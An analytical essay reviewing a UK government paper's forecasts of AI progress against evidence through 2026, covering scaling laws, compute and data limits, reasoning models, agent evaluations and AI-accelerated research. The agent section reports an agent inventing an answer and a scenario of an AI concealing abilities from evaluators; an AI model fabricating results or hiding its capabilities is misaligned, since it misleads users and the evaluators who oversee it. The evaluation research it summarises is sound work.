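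Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The penalty for its size adds 0.08 to its error and the penalty for its data adds 0.16, bringing it to about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply each by √10, or about 3.2, which lowers the error to about 1.86.

This looks like a small gain for the extra compute. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so a fall from 1.94 to 1.86 means that the typical probability rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 30% of the error above E, so the gains shrink steadily. But they are predictable, which persuades companies to spend the money. Whether such small gains matter depends on what they enable a model to do, which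 the formula doesn't cover.

The five constants come from fitting the formula to data, not from theory. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method: a computer starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid of possible values, adjusts the values until the formula fits the data as well as it can, and keeps the best result. The grid's limits are a rule of thumb. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the original constants fitted them badly, because the optimisation had stopped too early and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. With the corrected constants, E rises to 1.82, and the two models in the example have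 errors of about 1.97 and 1.92.

The correction somewhat lowers the estimated value of the next tenfold increase but doesn't change the shape of the scaling law. It also removes a conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods for estimating the best balance between size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested their advice against various changes to the data and method and found it robust. DSIT's claim that next-word error falls predictably is the best supported part of its argument.

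### From next-word error to useful abilities

DSIT argued that a model's next-word error, though of little direct interest to users, is a good indicator of its capabilities because it correlates strongly with performance on other tasks. It reproduced a graph by David Owen of Epoch AI, whose *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* tested how well one can forecast a model's scores from those of models trained with a tenth of the compute. The forecasts were wrong by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 points for single tasks, which is often enough to determine whether a model is useful.

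DSIT accepted this limit and added that some abilities had appeared suddenly. Its source was *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei and colleagues (2022), who called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Simple arithmetic is one of their examples. Scores for versions of GPT-3 stayed close to zero as training compute rose through several orders of magnitude, then jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 operations.

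Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 3%, one at 70% scores 17%, and one at 90% scores 59%. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but the score seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, the jump largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps on one large benchmark occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

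I think of this as a good explanation of the graphs, but it is less reassuring than it sounds.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a user, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A smooth curve also helps a forecaster only if somebody has measured the right skill in smaller models. DSIT called the interpretation contested and concluded that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, which holds whichever side is right.

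### Whether the inputs would keep growing

DSIT expected investment to grow rapidly for the next few years, and pointed to Anthropic's and OpenAI's deals with cloud companies and to reports that chip makers were expanding production. But in 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had thought it "almost certain" that compute could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate. CSET took that rate from OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than 11 times a year. Epoch AI found that growth for the largest models did slow after 2018, to about 4 times a year, but extending that slower trend from GPT-3 still predicts GPT-4's compute to within a factor of two.

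The slower trend has continued, as DSIT expected. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Matt Clifford was bolder when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the models of 2024 would have 10 to 100 times GPT-4's investment. For training compute, that forecast was too high. Grok 3, apparently the first model to pass 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, so the models of 2024 probably used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. If Clifford meant a company's total spending on compute, Anthropic's annual rate did rise about ninetyfold, but over three years, and much of that money pays for serving customers.

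### Whether a single obstacle could stop progress

DSIT argued that spending, hardware, algorithms and post-training enhancements can each improve AI independently, so a limit on any one of them was unlikely to stop progress overall. Its figures show that a single limit could still slow progress, however. Each year, tripled spending, cheaper hardware and algorithms that halve the compute needed together have the same effect as using 8.6 times as much compute. Without the growth in spending, the multiple is 2.9, and the same progress takes about twice as long.

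The drivers also depend on one another more than DSIT acknowledged. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have an error of 1.85, only slightly lower than that of the model with ten times the compute and a sensible balance of model size and data. A shortage of data therefore makes extra compute much less useful.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of what they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its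 predecessor grows with scale. If they are right, developers would have gained much less from the same ideas had compute stayed flat. DSIT's conclusion that one obstacle is unlikely to stop progress is still reasonable, but an obstacle to compute would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

### Money, electricity and text after 2030

DSIT thought developers would need new approaches to sustain the growth past 2030, because a single training run would cost hundreds of billions of pounds. In footnote 89, it started with a reported $50 million for GPT-4's compute, tripled that every year for seven years and arrived at $150 billion. The correct result is about $109 billion. The difference may be due to rounding, since Epoch AI put the growth at about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.16 times, which gives $158 billion.

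The error affects the result less than the choice of growth rate does. With the growth rate of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, the same calculation gives $23 billion in 2030. With the 3.5 times a year in Epoch AI's latest figures, it gives $322 billion. The 2023 study of training costs projected that the fast trend would not last. Its best estimate was that a training run would first cost more than $233 billion in 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062.

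*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power if trends continue. A company can use such a machine for many training runs, so each run would cost less. Power may be harder to obtain than money, as the largest AI data centres of 2026 are only approaching one gigawatt. DSIT did not mention power as a limit.

The supply of chips is another reason to expect a slowdown at some point. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Unless developers train for longer or use their chips more efficiently, the share of new chips used for the largest runs must double every year, which cannot go on indefinitely.

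The other limit DSIT identified was the supply of text. It cited the original version of the study by Villalobos and colleagues, which was more pessimistic than DSIT about high-quality text. Their summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They later concluded that more of the internet was usable because filtering of web pages had improved.

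The 2024 revision starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40% of this, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. Epoch AI puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest datasets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. If they grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, they will match the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Text could therefore run short before DSIT's date of 2030, although developers can supplement it with computer code, synthetic data, images and video.

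### Reasoning models

Since September 2024, developers have also improved models using a method that depends less on new text. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

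In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's success rate on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the rate to 86.7%. This second gain came from using more compute to answer the questions, without further training.

DSIT's account of compute was almost entirely about training, even though Epoch AI had already studied the effect of using more compute when a model answers. Epoch's *2023 Impact Report* describes techniques that let a trained model use 10 to 1,000 times more compute to answer, which improves it as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would. DSIT noted that models do better on mathematics when they think step by step, but treated this as a matter of prompting. It also cited *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI study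 of how to grade each step of a solution, but treated it as a source of better data.

This omission probably made DSIT's forecast too cautious. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so reinforcement learning and longer answers are the most likely explanation. They also make capability harder to forecast from a training run, because the same model can succeed or fail depending on how much its user spends on the answer.

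## Autonomous agents and the uncertainty about future progress

A language model on its own answers a request with text and then stops. To make it act, developers add a scaffold, which prompts the model for a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser and has it carry out the plan one step at a time. DSIT called the result an AI agent, a system that can take long sequences of actions towards a goal without human involvement.

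### How the loop works and how it gets stuck

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the mechanism. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of possible actions. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold runs the command and adds the reasoning, the command and its output to the prompt. The model uses the longer prompt to write its next action, and this repeats until the model returns an answer or somebody stops the run. Some scaffolds also let the model hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself, which starts with only the information that the first copy passes on.

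AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was the best-known agent of that year. GO-Science described one attempt to have it build an app. AutoGPT reportedly worked out what software and content it needed, got the tools, wrote the code, tested it and reviewed the results, asking and answering its own questions throughout. GO-Science warned that this account came from an unverified blog, and that other users often saw AutoGPT get stuck in a loop of questions and answers.

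A task like this could go wrong at the testing stage. If the code fails and the model misreads the error, the scaffold adds the failed attempt to the prompt, the model proposes the same fix again, and the prompt now contains the fix twice. Nothing in the scaffold forces a new approach, and a model trained to continue text may well continue the pattern. Kinniment and colleagues recorded several real cases, including an agent that created a Bitcoin wallet but then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access the wallet's credentials.

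DSIT concluded that agents struggled with most tasks, but it listed some things they could do, such as finding specific information online and helping to synthesise chemicals by searching the web and writing code for laboratory robots. Its other examples, organising parties in a world like *The Sims* and solving problems in games such as *Minecraft*, took place in simulations, where mistakes have few consequences.

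### The test of four agents

DSIT's main evidence on agents was the study by Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at ARC Evals (now METR). They built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each twelve tasks that a model might need to master before it could replicate autonomously. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded.

All nine successes came from the four easiest tasks. Every agent found a password on a computer. Two made a phone call through an online service, and two looked up the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election on Wikipedia. Only one listed the ten most-read BBC news articles. Two others collected headlines from the wrong part of the page, and the last went to the wrong page. In footnote 63, DSIT accurately describes the agents as "inconsistent" at this task. Even the one success may overstate their ability,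 because Kinniment and colleagues had developed their browsing tool partly on tasks like this one.

The agents failed the harder tasks in some strange ways. One of the GPT-4 agents was supposed to steal a student's password in a phishing test the student had agreed to, but it researched a different person with the same name. When asked to find two new employees of a company and their email addresses, the Claude agent invented an answer. It also failed to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It wrote a script without checking where the scaffold was, then tested the script with a command that would have shut down the agent itself if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

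Each agent attempted each task only once, so the exact counts mean little. The models always chose the most probable next token, and Kinniment and colleagues thought changing this setting might affect how often agents got stuck. When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, a human overrode the refusal, so the results measure ability rather than willingness. The overall results still agree with other evidence from the time. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such tests, the best GPT-4 agent succeeded at only 10.59% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of common types of website.

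Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results provided little evidence about the next generation of agents, which might have better scaffolds, extra fine-tuning or larger models. The study would have been a poor basis for a forecast, and DSIT was right to use it as evidence about 2023.

### Measuring agents since 2023

METR needed a scale that could follow agents as they improved, and introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The idea is to express the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a skilled person, and then to find the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to each agent's results:

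P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

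The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's January 2026 update. Growth has since been faster, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models' horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling about every four months.

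These figures are imprecise. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figures rely on new, harder tasks. The difficulty of measuring long horizons also affected forecasting by Ajeya Cotra, whose work DSIT had cited as evidence that AI progress surprised forecasters. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this already seemed too low by March, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to Cotra's original guess, but the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

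Time horizons also leave out a lot of work. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people timed for the human comparison had no prior knowledge of the project, so an employee who knew the code might be much quicker. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

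METR's November update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain some of the gap, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

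The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, covers a broader range of work. They gave agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. People then judged whether the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

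This is a more direct test of economically useful work than a time horizon, but it leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also counts a nearly acceptable result as a failure, so a modest improvement in quality can raise the score a lot. Even so, DSIT's statement that agents "struggle to perform most tasks" would need much more qualification today. The best agent still fails on most freelance projects, but now by a fairly small margin.

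### When human-level agents might arrive

DSIT also discussed "advanced general-purpose AI agents", which would be highly autonomous and "perform most economically valuable tasks better than human experts". The wording resembles that of OpenAI's charter, but DSIT's standard is higher because the charter compares systems with "humans" rather than experts.

The paper gave three kinds of evidence that such agents might come soon. Several leading companies aimed to build them and believed they might succeed before 2030. Some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort put the chance above 10% by 2035. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent also gave human-level machine intelligence a chance above 10% by that year. DSIT cited three surveys, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents, but only 17 to 20% of those invited had replied. The two earlier surveys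 found no significant sign that this had biased the results, though DSIT acknowledged that they could have missed some bias.

The surveys measure something slightly different from what DSIT was discussing. In the earliest, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did most tasks better than experts could arrive much earlier.

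However, DSIT also wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, and did not agree that it was a concern. It added that people had often predicted AI breakthroughs that never came. A researcher could give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035, as in the surveys, and still not expect it within twenty years. Suppose a researcher in 2023 thought that human-level AI, if it had not already arrived, had the same chance of arriving each year. A 10% chance by 2035 then means about 0.9% a year, which gives a 16% chance by 2043 and does not reach 50% until about 2102.

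DSIT's footnote 102 gives two sources for the sceptical statement, and neither supports it well. One is a survey in which Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed with various claims, but not when they expected human-level AI. The respondents split almost evenly on the importance of AGI, which doesn't show that most of them saw no concern. The other source is an article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, and is mainly evidence of his own view.

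Annex A contains better evidence. GO-Science reported that in surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. Nearly all of that range is more than twenty years after 2023. DSIT was therefore probably right about what most researchers expected, but its use of "other" is misleading, because many of the sceptics had also given a 10% chance by 2035. The claim that most of them were unconcerned remains unsupported.

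Researchers' expectations were changing quickly when DSIT published its paper. That same autumn, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in their survey of the year before. But when they asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. I would give these dates little weight as predictions, but they are good evidence that researchers disagreed and were uncertain.

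Arvind Narayanan, one of DSIT's eight reviewers, set out a sceptical case with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations and laws change. With electricity, this took decades because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. They also argue that benchmarks favour work that is easy to score. For example, a bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work.

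METR's results on judgement tasks fit this argument, and Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that they were no surprise. The rise in the Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because clients had paid for those projects. But much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about how fast AI will change the economy, while DSIT's definition is about what an agent can do. Companies could have agents that meet this definition for years before most workplaces used them.

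### AI that speeds up AI research

One reason progress might exceed these forecasts is that AI could help improve AI. DSIT noted that models already helped researchers create training data, write code and improve the design of other models. It thought further automation might accelerate progress significantly and leave less time to prepare for the risks. In 2023 such an acceleration was mostly speculation, since people still did most of the research.

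The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. If that pace continued without increasing, four years would bring as much progress as eight years at the old rate.

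Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR has, however, criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 it concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about this risk, partly because the report relied on a small survey of staff, and people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

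A doubling of speed does not necessarily lead to ever-faster progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose earlier work on this subject DSIT cited, describes the process as a loop. Better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if each turn of the loop improves the models enough to make the next turn faster.

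Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the step from better models to more research work is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the next step, because researchers also need compute to run experiments. Progress has doubled in speed without being limited by compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but compute could still become a limit later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs. Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he thinks an explosion in capability afterwards is only moderately more likely.

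### Uncertainty in Annex A

GO-Science was more explicit than DSIT about why AI forecasts are hard to trust. People who predicted that AGI would arrive soon often had a commercial interest in doing so, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investment. Independent experts had less reason to exaggerate, but usually could not see inside the companies' models. Quantitative forecasts could also miss the effects of regulation, public attitudes or combinations of several AI systems. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. Several at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years.

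Much of this disagreement was about scaling. Some experts thought more compute, data and money would keep producing breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought scaling had limits, and that developers would also need significant advances in model design, algorithms and hardware. Many held views in between. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 don't clearly settle this, because they combined a new training method with a great deal of compute.

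GO-Science named four problems, any one of which might make the existing approach falter: a shortage of compute, a shortage of good training data, a plateau in the scaling laws, or slower adoption than expected. DSIT thought a single obstacle was unlikely to stop progress. Both could be right, because developers who can no longer scale up may still find another approach, but GO-Science's list makes it clearer what to watch. Slow adoption is also a useful addition to DSIT's list of limits, since companies need customers to pay for ever-larger models.

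Instead of a forecast, GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | The most capable AI in 2030 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers have combined AI systems into highly capable agents | Accidents and attacks that authorities struggle to control |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems automate work in some sectors | Unemployment and a public backlash |
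| AI "Wild West" | Many developers offer a wide range of moderately capable systems | Widespread fraud, impersonation and other misuse |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company has launched what it calls AGI, which may be able to improve itself | Evaluators cannot tell whether it is concealing abilities |
| AI disappoints | Systems are somewhat better than in 2023 but still struggle with tasks of several steps | Disillusioned users and investors |

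GO-Science gave no probabilities and left out any largely favourable future, because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult ones. The scenarios therefore show the range of capability it considered plausible, not what it thought most likely. By the end of 2026, agents had already passed the bottom of that range. In "AI disappoints", complex reasoning was still a problem in 2030. Even "Unpredictable advanced AI" put the breakthrough in agents in the late 2020s and credited it to open-source developers, whereas the strongest agents of 2026 run on models from the large companies.
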